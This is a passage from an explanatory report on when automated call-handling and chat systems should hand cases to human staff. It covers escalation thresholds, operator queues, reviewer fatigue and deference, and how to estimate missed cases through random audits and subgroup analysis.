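Designers can correct for some changes. Suppose the share of older callers rises, but the software is still as likely to misunderstand people of a given age as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that designers can keep the guarantee by giving more weight to the labelled calls from older people. This doesn't help if people have started describing their symptoms differently.

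For other changes, they bound how much worse the miss rate can get using total variation distance, which measures the difference between two sources of data on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The limit on the miss rate rises by the sum of these distances over all the labelled cases. With 100 cases that each differ from today's calls by 0.01, the limit rises from 10% to 110%, so it no longer guarantees anything, even though the real miss rate may barely have changed.

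Kotte tested thresholds for open-weight language models on tasks such as finding names in text and answering questions. Thresholds chosen by rules of thumb missed their error targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Kotte also used conformal risk control to choose thresholds on one dataset, then applied them to another where the overall error rate was above the target. In this test, 14 of the 16 attempts exceeded the target.

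Adjusting the threshold after each result cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it didn't fix these 14. A monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including those the system had withheld, approved none of the 16. The equivalent for a phone service would be to suspend automatic acceptance until staff had labelled enough new calls.

A service may also find that no threshold meets its cap with the staff it has. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends treating such a system as unfit to work unsupervised, and forbids loosening the threshold after seeing the test errors. Otherwise, designers could keep adjusting the threshold until the system happened to pass on the test set.

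### Language models that decide for themselves

Some newer systems let the language model decide when to involve a person instead of setting an explicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision. Each model predicted real human choices, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, a lender would approve a loan or people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. It then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate.

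The researchers usually gave the model a hint about the likely accuracy of its prediction, for example that 91% of applicants with a similar credit score had received a loan. They varied the hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
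| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the researchers' linear fit, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Neither model size nor developer predicted the threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company, have thresholds 38 points apart.

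None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models what errors and escalations cost. But under the cost rule, a 53% threshold makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and a 91% threshold if it costs about 11 times as much. A company that replaced one model with the other could change its review workload and error rate without intending to.

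The researchers also compared how often each model escalated with and without hints, and used this to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was higher than the real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's was close to its real accuracy overall (80% against 78%), but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These inferences are indirect, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, which makes them less reliable.

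DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
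| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even with minimal reasoning, but hardly changed Qwen3.5-9B's choices until it could reason about them. Even with stated costs and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the others, so their results are less precise.

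Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model almost always made the right choice, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and on film recommendations, a task it wasn't trained on.

When the researchers removed the hints, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still followed the calculation but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the decision depends most on that figure, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to calculate the cost rule, which a line of ordinary code can do without error, but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

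## What happens when a call reaches a person

When the system transfers a caller to a person, the caller usually has to wait. The thresholds in the previous section account for the reviewer's time, but not for the chance that no reviewer is free or that the reviewer misses the problem. Escalating the right call doesn't help if the caller hangs up while on hold or a tired nurse skims past the symptom.

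### VoiceDialer and the wait for an operator

VoiceDialer was a Microsoft phone system that connected callers to employees by name, using a directory of more than 20,000 people. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) and *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) are about when the system should stop and transfer a caller to an operator.

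The later study used logs of about 60,000 calls. The system connected 45% of callers by itself. Another 25% pressed a key to get an operator, and 13% hung up. The system transferred the rest because it had made too many mistakes (12%) or had concluded that the name wasn't in the directory (6%). A call could last at most four steps, and in each step the system processed something the caller had said. This limit and the maximum number of mistakes stayed the same whether the operators were idle or had a long queue.

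Horvitz and Paek replaced the fixed rule with models trained on the logs, which predicted at each step how the call would end and how long that would take. The models used the spread of the recogniser's confidence scores, the number of attempts at the name and whether the same name recurred among the recogniser's guesses. They predicted the outcome correctly for 69% to 86% of calls, depending on the step. For callers who didn't hang up, accuracy was 90% at the first step, 75% at the third and 82% at the fourth.

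The policy transfers a caller when the expected time with the machine is longer than the time it would take to get help from an operator. Let m be the expected remaining time with the machine, s the chance that the machine succeeds, and w the time needed to reach an operator and get help. A caller who stays spends m with the machine and, if it fails, w as well. The policy therefore transfers the caller when

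m + (1 − s) × w > w

which is the same as

w < m / s

If the machine needs another 30 seconds on average and has a 50% chance of success, a transfer saves time whenever an operator can help within 60 seconds. If the next reply goes badly and the chance of success falls to 20%, that limit rises to 150 seconds.

Horvitz and Paek tested the policy by replaying logged calls with assumed waits for an operator of 0 to 120 seconds. With no wait, the policy transferred everyone immediately, and it kept more callers with the automated system as the wait grew. At waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, it shortened the average call and made call lengths less variable. Callers who had eventually pressed a key for an operator would have reached one sooner. Including callers whom the old system had transferred by itself made the average time saved larger but more variable.

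These savings come from a simulation that generously assumes operators always solve the problem immediately, callers never hang up, and no transfer makes anyone else wait longer. In practice, a policy that sends more callers to operators whenever the queue is short will lengthen the queue. A drop in the recogniser's accuracy can lengthen it too. VoiceDialer got worse at recognising names between tunings, as employees left and new ones joined, so a policy that responded to the drop would have sent operators more calls.

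### What a busy hour does to the queue

The 2004 study by Paek and Horvitz combined predictions of which calls would fail with a model of the operators' queue. An invented example shows why the queue matters. Suppose a team of 10 operators receives a call every 5 seconds on average, and each call takes 32 seconds to handle. The waiting times below are calculated from these three numbers.

About 6.4 new calls arrive in the time it takes to serve one (32 / 5), so on average 6.4 of the 10 operators are busy. Calls arrive unevenly, however, and sometimes all ten are busy at once. A standard result called the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new caller has to wait. If a is the average number of busy operators and c is the number on duty, then

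P(wait) = T / (S + T)

where T = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The average wait over all callers is P(wait) divided by the operators' spare capacity, which is the number of calls per second they could serve minus the number that arrive. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies the same formula to the agents' requests for human approval.

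| Calls | Operators busy on average | Callers who wait | Average wait of those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 6.4 of 10 | 14% | 9 seconds |
| 25% more | 8.0 of 10 | 41% | 16 seconds |
| 50% more | 9.6 of 10 | 86% | 80 seconds |
| 60% more | All 10 | Eventually everyone | Keeps growing |

A 25% rise in calls nearly triples the share of callers who wait. Most of the waits are short because each call takes only about half a minute. If ten nurses were equally busy with five-minute calls, the average waits in the first three rows would be about 1.4, 2.5 and 12.5 minutes. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution and that nobody hangs up. In practice some callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else, but they may include the person who most needed help.

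A fixed confidence threshold sends roughly the same share of calls to people at any hour, so 25% more incoming calls means about 25% more transfers. To get back to 14% of callers waiting, the service would need 12 operators instead of 10, or would have to transfer a fifth fewer calls. A threshold that works well in quiet hours can therefore fail in busy ones. *SARC* also concludes that designers can't set escalation rules separately from staffing.

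One response is to lower the confidence threshold as the queue grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review centre where each escalation has a fixed cost plus a congestion cost that rises more and more steeply as tasks pile up. Under the cost rule, if an error costs $100 and the cost of a review rises from $2 in a quiet hour to $5 when other callers are waiting, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.95. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) considers a harder version of the problem, in which the company has to learn how often its chatbot succeeds and how fast its staff work while keeping the queues under control.

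This makes sense for a company directory, but a fever is just as serious when the lines are busy. A health service could instead keep its triggers for serious symptoms fixed and move only doubtful calls from live transfer to after-call review when the queue is long. The worst option is to accept the machine's answer whenever no person is free, because that removes the safeguard when the service is busiest.

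The hardest calls also tend to reach people last, after the machine has handled the easy ones. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workplace where AI reduces the average time staff spend on a task but occasionally leaves them with a lot of rework. Because task times become less predictable, waits are longer than they would be without AI, unless staff were already close to capacity. A service that halves its nurses' average workload per call may still have longer queues if it also halves the number of nurses.

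### How Alibaba's workers took over failing chats

A person who takes over a failing conversation also has to repair it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 field experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard problems, such as questions about payments, while they continued to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers had no agent.

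One algorithm checked for requests that the agent couldn't handle (technical escalation), and another checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service (emotional escalation). Workers could also take over before either algorithm escalated the chat. The worker who took over then finished the chat.

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers without the agent handled from the start. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches. The researchers measured changes in the logarithm of duration, which are converted here to percentages.

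| | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker stepped in | No escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4,879 | 954 | 1,362 | 3,874 |
| Duration | +21% | +50% | +10% | −48% |
| Customers who came back about the same problem within a week (percentage points) | +0.4 | +6.0 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.01 | −0.93 | −0.52 | −0.86 |

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, though the chat took longer. After an emotional escalation, they gave much lower ratings and were more likely to come back with the same problem. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings fell by less and repeat contacts may have fallen, although that change could be due to chance.

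Customers rated the chats without an escalation almost as badly as the emotional escalations, although they were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated. There were also four times as many of these chats as emotional escalations. When each change in rating is weighted by the number of chats, the chats without an escalation account for about two-thirds of the total drop, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Better handling of angry customers would therefore have recovered only a small part of what Alibaba lost in ratings.

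The researchers also used a language model to score the content of the messages workers sent after taking over. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

| After the takeover | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |
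| Quality of solutions, from 1 to 3 | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy, from 1 to 3 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers were just as polite to the frustrated customers but did less to solve their problems. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as unlikely to be saved and conserved their effort. The clearest difference is in proactivity, such as offering an explanation or following up without being asked. The other differences are small, at about one message in ten and one second per reply. The researchers also point out that workers contributed only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones. This is partly because workers took over the emotional chats later, which left fewer exchanges for them to contribute.

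Pay may also have lowered workers' effort after every kind of escalation, though it can't explain why they tried harder after some kinds than others. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but their pay for the agent's chats seems to have depended only on the number of chats.

### Late triggers or harder chats?

Emotional escalations usually came late in a chat, when the customer was already upset, while the other two kinds came much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. Measures that penalise late handoffs, such as Golden Transfer within Tolerance, are based on the same idea.

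However, Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when the triggers fired. The factors used for matching included the subject of each chat, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier ratings. The matching couldn't account for what happened after that first message, which is what sets off a frustration trigger.

Suppose one customer in ten gets angry whoever serves them, perhaps because they want a refund the rules don't allow. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and the rest give 4. If the trigger picks out exactly the angry customers, their average rating is 2. The chats matched with theirs started out the same way, but only a tenth of those customers became angry, so their average is 3.8. The escalated chats look 1.8 points worse even though neither the agent nor the timing did any harm.

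The drop of 0.93 points therefore probably mixes three things: customers who would have been angry anyway, customers whom the agent made angry, and harm from leaving customers with the agent for too long. Only the last supports an earlier trigger. The better results when workers stepped in don't prove that an earlier trigger would help either, because workers may have chosen the chats they thought they could save.

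In a cleaner experiment, the system would transfer a random half of chats at the customer's first mild sign of frustration and leave the rest until the usual threshold. If the early group gave better ratings, timing would be the reason. Until somebody runs this test, it seems reasonable to transfer people early when staff are free, but not to expect this to remove most of the gap.

Alibaba's workers also did slightly better on chats that never involved the agent. Ratings for these chats rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched from them to other customers less often. Ratings across all chats did not change significantly. Specialists who only supervised the agent might notice frustration sooner, but they would spend their shifts with unhappy customers and could become less familiar with ordinary problems.

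### Reviewers who seldom find anything

Most of what after-call reviewers read is harmless, which makes them worse at spotting the exceptions. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other things when targets were rare, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The increase in the evidence people needed was larger when they learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding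 them how rare targets were. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the true effect may be weaker than the average.

Drifting attention may be a separate cause of misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help more than reminders to be careful.

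This complicates the choice of a threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls recorded as "no symptoms", reviewers get 800 calls at a threshold of 0.95, and 74 of them are wrong. At 0.99 they get 2,000 calls, and 92 are wrong, so the share with an error falls from 9% to under 5%. If reviewers miss 20% of the errors at the lower threshold and 30% at the higher one, they find about 59 and 64. The extra 1,200 reviews then catch 5 more errors, instead of the 18 that perfect reviewers would catch. If the miss rate at the higher threshold rose to 36%, the extra reviews would catch no more errors. These miss rates are invented, and searching an image isn't the same as reading a transcript, but anyone who assumes perfect reviewers will overstate the benefit of a stricter threshold.

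Adding more reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, each student missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students did even worse. The arithmetic is simple for three reviewers. If each has a chance p of catching a case, at least two of them catch it with probability

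p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers miss cases independently and each catches fewer than half, a majority vote of three catches fewer cases than one reviewer would alone. For example, three reviewers who each catch 40% of cases would catch only 35% by majority vote. If the service acted whenever any one of them raised a concern, they would catch up to 78%, with more false alarms. That 78% would be lower in practice because reviewers tend to miss the same cases.

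Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave users feedback after these. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the share of known images that were cancerous to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the images that needed labels hadn't changed.

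Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With the 20% feedback, labels that combined nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When users gave probabilities, the researchers corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of them, and then corrected the average because it was still systematically too low. This reduced misses to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%.

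A calling service could copy this by adding old calls with known symptoms to the reviewers' queue and telling them afterwards what they had missed. These practice calls would take up time, and reviewers might start to see symptoms that aren't there. The method also might not work on transcripts, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn even in the laboratory.

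### False flags and ignored alerts

People can also stop reading flags after seeing too many false ones. Most of the recent evidence comes from hospitals, where software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of doctors found such alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing some without reading them. The hospital then removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that those alerts had little effect.

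Managers and the people who receive alerts often worry about different errors. In interviews reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians said that false alerts made them lose trust and override most alerts, including appropriate ones. Those in charge of safety worried more that an alert might fail to appear. Both concerns are reasonable, but a manager who lowers the alert threshold after every missed case can end up with more missed cases, because staff stop reading the alerts.

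It is less clear how many alerts are too many. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The busiest wards may also have the most alerts, so the number of alerts may not be the cause. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that an override doesn't prove fatigue, because the alert may have been a duplicate or wrong.

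Flagged calls also differ somewhat from hospital alerts because a pop-up interrupts a doctor who is doing something else, while a public servant who reviews CareCall's logs has set out to read them. Fatigue is a bigger danger when flags go to nurses in the middle of other work, as in a live transfer. But even people whose whole job is to check alerts can struggle. In one large computer security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

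### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A reviewer can read a log carefully and still accept a wrong answer because the machine suggested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

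Training doesn't remove the effect. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those given correct advice. Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites an experiment in which a biased AI system lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the image the system had used did not significantly reduce the drop.

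These experiments had far more machine errors than a phone service would, and their participants were making diagnoses, which is harder than checking whether somebody said yes. But deferring to the machine is especially harmful in after-call review, because doubt triggers are meant to catch records that look fine but may be wrong. If the reviewer glances at "no fever" and accepts it as plausible, any error stays in the record.

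Machine findings can also keep reviewers alert. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes. When the researchers hid the machine's findings, one of two reviewers marked far fewer scenes than the other. With the findings visible, the same person marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that other reviewers marked. But when reviewers accepted a finding, they kept the machine's description of the mistake 91% of the time. The software filled in that description by default, so some reviewers may not have bothered to change it.

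### What to show the reviewer

A person reviewing a flagged call needs to see every trigger that fired, described in words such as "two failed replies to the fever question". The reviewer then knows where to look and whether the caller may need medical advice or only needs to hear the same question again.

Reviewers also need the transcript, including the system's questions, because they can't interpret a reply like "Yeah" without the question. The screen could hide the recorded answer until reviewers have entered their own, so that they are less likely to defer to it. This would add a few seconds per call. The experiments on deference suggest it should help, although none tested it on phone calls.

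Reviewers also need the audio, because a transcript can't show that the recogniser misheard a word or that the caller was crying. They rarely need the whole call, though. In the earlier example, escalating on any trigger flagged 1,355 of 10,000 calls. If each lasted 40 seconds, as in South Gyeongsang, playing them all in full would take about 15 hours, while playing only a five-second clip of each doubtful reply would take less than two. Reviewers could open the full recording when the clip was unclear or when the flag concerned the whole call, as with an unusual number of turns.

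A nurse who takes a live transfer has no time to review the call first. One line on the screen with the caller's name, the question that failed and the last reply would let the nurse start with "I understand you've been feeling feverish", so the caller doesn't have to begin again. Leaving out information also slows people down. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant complained of needing six clicks to get a single answer.

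Reviewers should be able to correct the record, phone the caller back and pass an urgent case to a doctor without asking permission. They also need a way to mark a call as "can't tell". Otherwise they will have to record an unclear call as a yes or a no, as the classifier did.

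## How to estimate the cases that were missed

Staff learn about a missed case only if somebody checks a call that the system did not escalate. In the invented example of 10,000 calls, escalating on any trigger sends 1,355 calls to reviewers, who find 89 that needed a person. Another 11 are among the 8,645 calls that nobody reviews.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
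| **Escalated and reviewed** | 89 | 1,266 | 1,355 |
| **Not escalated** | 11 (unseen) | 8,634 (unseen) | 8,645 |

If staff calculate the catch rate from the reviewed calls alone, they get 89 out of 89, or 100%, and would get 100% however many cases the system missed. If two of the 11 missed callers phone back to complain, the catch rate appears to be 89 out of 91, or 98%, when the true rate is 89%.

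Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when people who test positive are more likely to get a definitive check than people who test negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists "referral", "ascertainment" and "work-up" bias as other names for it. The one symptom CareCall is known to have missed was in a call that reached a person anyway.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use an invented example to show how large the bias can be. In it, 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if people who didn't have a biopsy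 had cancer at the same rates as those with the same scan result who did, there would be about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. The corrected catch rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients who looked ill, the 40 biopsies would not represent the 400 people with normal scans. A calling service can avoid this problem by choosing the calls to review at random.

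### Auditing calls that raised no flag

An audit sample fills in the unseen row of the table. It takes four steps:

1. List every call that nobody reviewed, including hang-ups, and have a computer pick some at random.
2. Have a person listen to each recording and decide whether the call needed a person, without seeing the system's answers or confidence. Mixing audit calls with flagged ones stops the listener from guessing which is which.
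3. Scale up the result to all the unreviewed calls.
4. Calculate how far the estimate could be off by chance.

The formulas for the third step are:

estimated misses = unreviewed calls × (misses found / calls audited)

estimated catch rate = cases caught / (cases caught + estimated misses)

For the fourth step, suppose the audit covers n calls and finds no misses. The highest miss rate that would still give a 5% chance of finding none is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table shows some possible results for the example, and its last two columns use the same 5% standard.

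| Calls audited | Misses found | Estimated misses | Estimated catch rate | Upper limit on misses | Lower limit on catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 86 | 51% |
| 300 | 1 | 29 | 76% | 136 | 40% |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 17 | 84% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 12 | 89% | 36 | 71% |

An audit of 300 calls cannot give the right answer here, because finding a single miss lowers the estimated share of cases caught from 100% to 76%. The auditors have about a 68% chance of finding no misses, but even then, up to 1% of the unreviewed calls, or 86 calls, could be misses.

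Lowering that limit to 0.2% takes an audit of about 1,500 calls that finds no misses. That is more than the 1,355 calls the triggers flagged, and listening to them at 40 seconds each would take about 17 hours. A service can spread the work over several weeks if its callers and software stay much the same. But if there are 11 misses among the 8,645 calls, an audit of 1,500 has about a 12% chance of finding none, so the service would probably need a larger audit to show that its miss rate is below 0.2%.

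Published medical studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a catch rate of 100% after correcting for verification bias. If the examinations had found cancer in one woman with a negative test, the corrected rate would have been 70%.

Auditors also overlook some rare cases, which makes the estimate of misses too low. Mixing old calls with known answers into their queue shows roughly how many they overlook.

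### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can get a better estimate from the same number of calls by checking a larger share of the doubtful ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,645 unreviewed calls have confidence scores just above the threshold and include 8 of the 11 misses. The other 7,645 include the remaining 3. The auditors check 500 calls from the first group and 1,000 from the second.

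Each audited call in the first group then stands for two calls (1,000 / 500), and each in the second stands for about 7.6 (7,645 / 1,000). If the auditors find 4 misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 4 × 2, or 8 misses. Without the weights, they would scale up 4 in 1,500 to all 8,645 calls and get about 23.

In this example, the typical error (the standard deviation) falls from about 7 misses with a simple random sample to about 5. The gain is modest because much of the uncertainty comes from the second group. Even if reviewers find no misses in 1,000 of those calls, there could still be up to about 23 among all 7,645.

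Auditing only calls with scores near the threshold would therefore be a mistake. The verifier that Pitis and colleagues tested on insurance calls was highly confident about most of the violations it missed, so such an audit would have overlooked them.

### Other evidence of missed cases

Test calls with known answers are much more efficient than audits. In the example, 300 audited calls contain fewer than one missed case on average. If staff phone the system 300 times and report a fever each time, all 300 calls test whether it misses a fever.

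Realistic test calls are hard to make. Staff know which answers the system is designed to recognise, and synthetic voices are too easy for it to transcribe. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared real recordings of English-speaking children with synthetic versions of the same sentences. Whisper Large V3, a widely used speech recogniser, had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real ones. Replaying real calls in which people reported symptoms would be a better test, but it would leave out symptoms that nobody recognised at the time.

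Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they come only from people who notice a mistake. A nurse could instead phone a random sample of people a few hours later and ask the same questions. Some won't pick up, and others will have developed a fever since the first call.

A service can also have people check every call for a trial period. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, did this with an early version of Dora, the cataract follow-up system. An eye doctor listened to each call live and decided, without knowing Dora's decision, whether the patient needed further review. Dora identified 94% of the patients who the doctor decided needed it.

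The doctors wanted to review four patients whom Dora would have discharged, but when a clinician called them back, none needed a review. Hospital records showed 11 other possible misses among the 117 patients Dora would have discharged. These 11 later had an unexpected change in their care, such as new eye drops or an extra appointment, but the doctors would have discharged them too.

No patient appears on both lists. The first list compares Dora with a doctor on the same call, while the second includes problems that a telephone call may not be able to detect. Before counting missed cases, a service needs to decide which kind it means.

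Trials can also leave out the people the software is most likely to misunderstand. In one trial, the researchers excluded people with hearing impairments, cognitive difficulties or limited English, and only 225 of the 767 suitable patients agreed to take part.

Hospital records are easier to use once a system is in routine service. In *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, Higham, Sideri and colleagues followed a later version of Dora at two groups of English hospitals. Dora found "no concerns" in 767 of the 1,213 patients who completed a call. Only about two of those 767 patients (0.3%) needed an unplanned change in care within two weeks.

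That rate is about a thirtieth of the 9% in the earlier trial. The time limit probably explains part of the gap, because the trial searched records up to three months after surgery. Records may also omit patients who were treated elsewhere.

Dora's developer also arranged for trained staff to check at least 10% of the calls. A random tenth of the 767 "no concerns" calls would be about 77. If staff found no misses among them, the true miss rate could still be nearly 4%.

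The effect of the time limit is clearer in a much larger study of human telephone advice. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) linked the records of 40,261 callers to Britain's NHS 111 helpline with hospital data and death registrations. About 1,200 callers died or needed organ support within 30 days, and call handlers, guided by software, had recommended urgent help for 74.2% of them. Among callers who died or needed organ support within three days, the figure was 81.4%. Some people with mild symptoms when they called probably got worse later, so a longer period includes more cases that nobody could have caught during the call.

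A bad outcome doesn't always mean someone made a mistake. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* reports that 70 people died or needed organ support after the ambulance service did not initially send an ambulance. Not sending one may have been right for some of them, such as people already receiving end-of-life care.

Missed cases that are mild may not appear in the records. If a nurse checks every flagged call but the service relies on hospital records for the rest, a missed fever that clears up in two days will count as a correct "no symptoms" result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and notes that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is.

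The NHS 111 study also found that, among callers who became seriously ill, those who had contacted the service twice had 1.77 times the odds of having been wrongly judged non-urgent, compared with those who had called once. For three or more contacts, the odds were about four times as high as for one. An automated service could therefore escalate repeat callers, or at least audit more of their calls.

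### Miss rates for different groups

An overall catch rate can hide poor results for some groups. In the example, the system catches 89 of 100 cases. Suppose 40 of those 100 cases are people over 70, and the system catches 30 of them (75%) but 59 of the 60 younger people (98%).

Escalating doubtful answers can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) by having classifiers withhold their least confident answers on five image and text datasets. In one task, the classifier judged how two sentences were related and relied too much on negation words such as "no". When it answered only the half of the questions it was more confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group of examples and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage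 points.

In a test on photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as more answers were withheld. This happens when most of a group's wrong answers are given with high confidence. Suppose a system is wrong about 10 of 100 older callers, always with high confidence, and right about the other 90, but with low confidence for 40 of them. If those 40 calls are sent to reviewers, all 10 errors remain among the 60 unreviewed calls, where the error rate is 17% instead of the original 10%. Reviewers have read 40 more logs without finding any of the missed cases.

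A high escalation rate in one group doesn't show that the group is well protected. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence thresholds withhold answers most often for the smallest groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that withholding uncertain answers can increase existing disparities. A service needs to measure false flags and missed cases separately for each group.

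Jones and colleagues had better results when they first trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for all groups. Withholding answers then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires group labels in the training data, which a phone service may not have.

Some of the differences between groups in a calling system start in speech recognition. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which older people read out commands for a voice assistant. The word error rate was 22% for those with normal cognition and 27% for those with mild cognitive impairment. *WildElder* (2025) reports that errors on Chinese speech were fairly stable between the ages of 70 and 85 but rose markedly after that, an increase that a single "over 70" group would hide.

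Results also vary greatly by language. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on older people and on people with accents.

| Speakers | Error rates in English | Error rates in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
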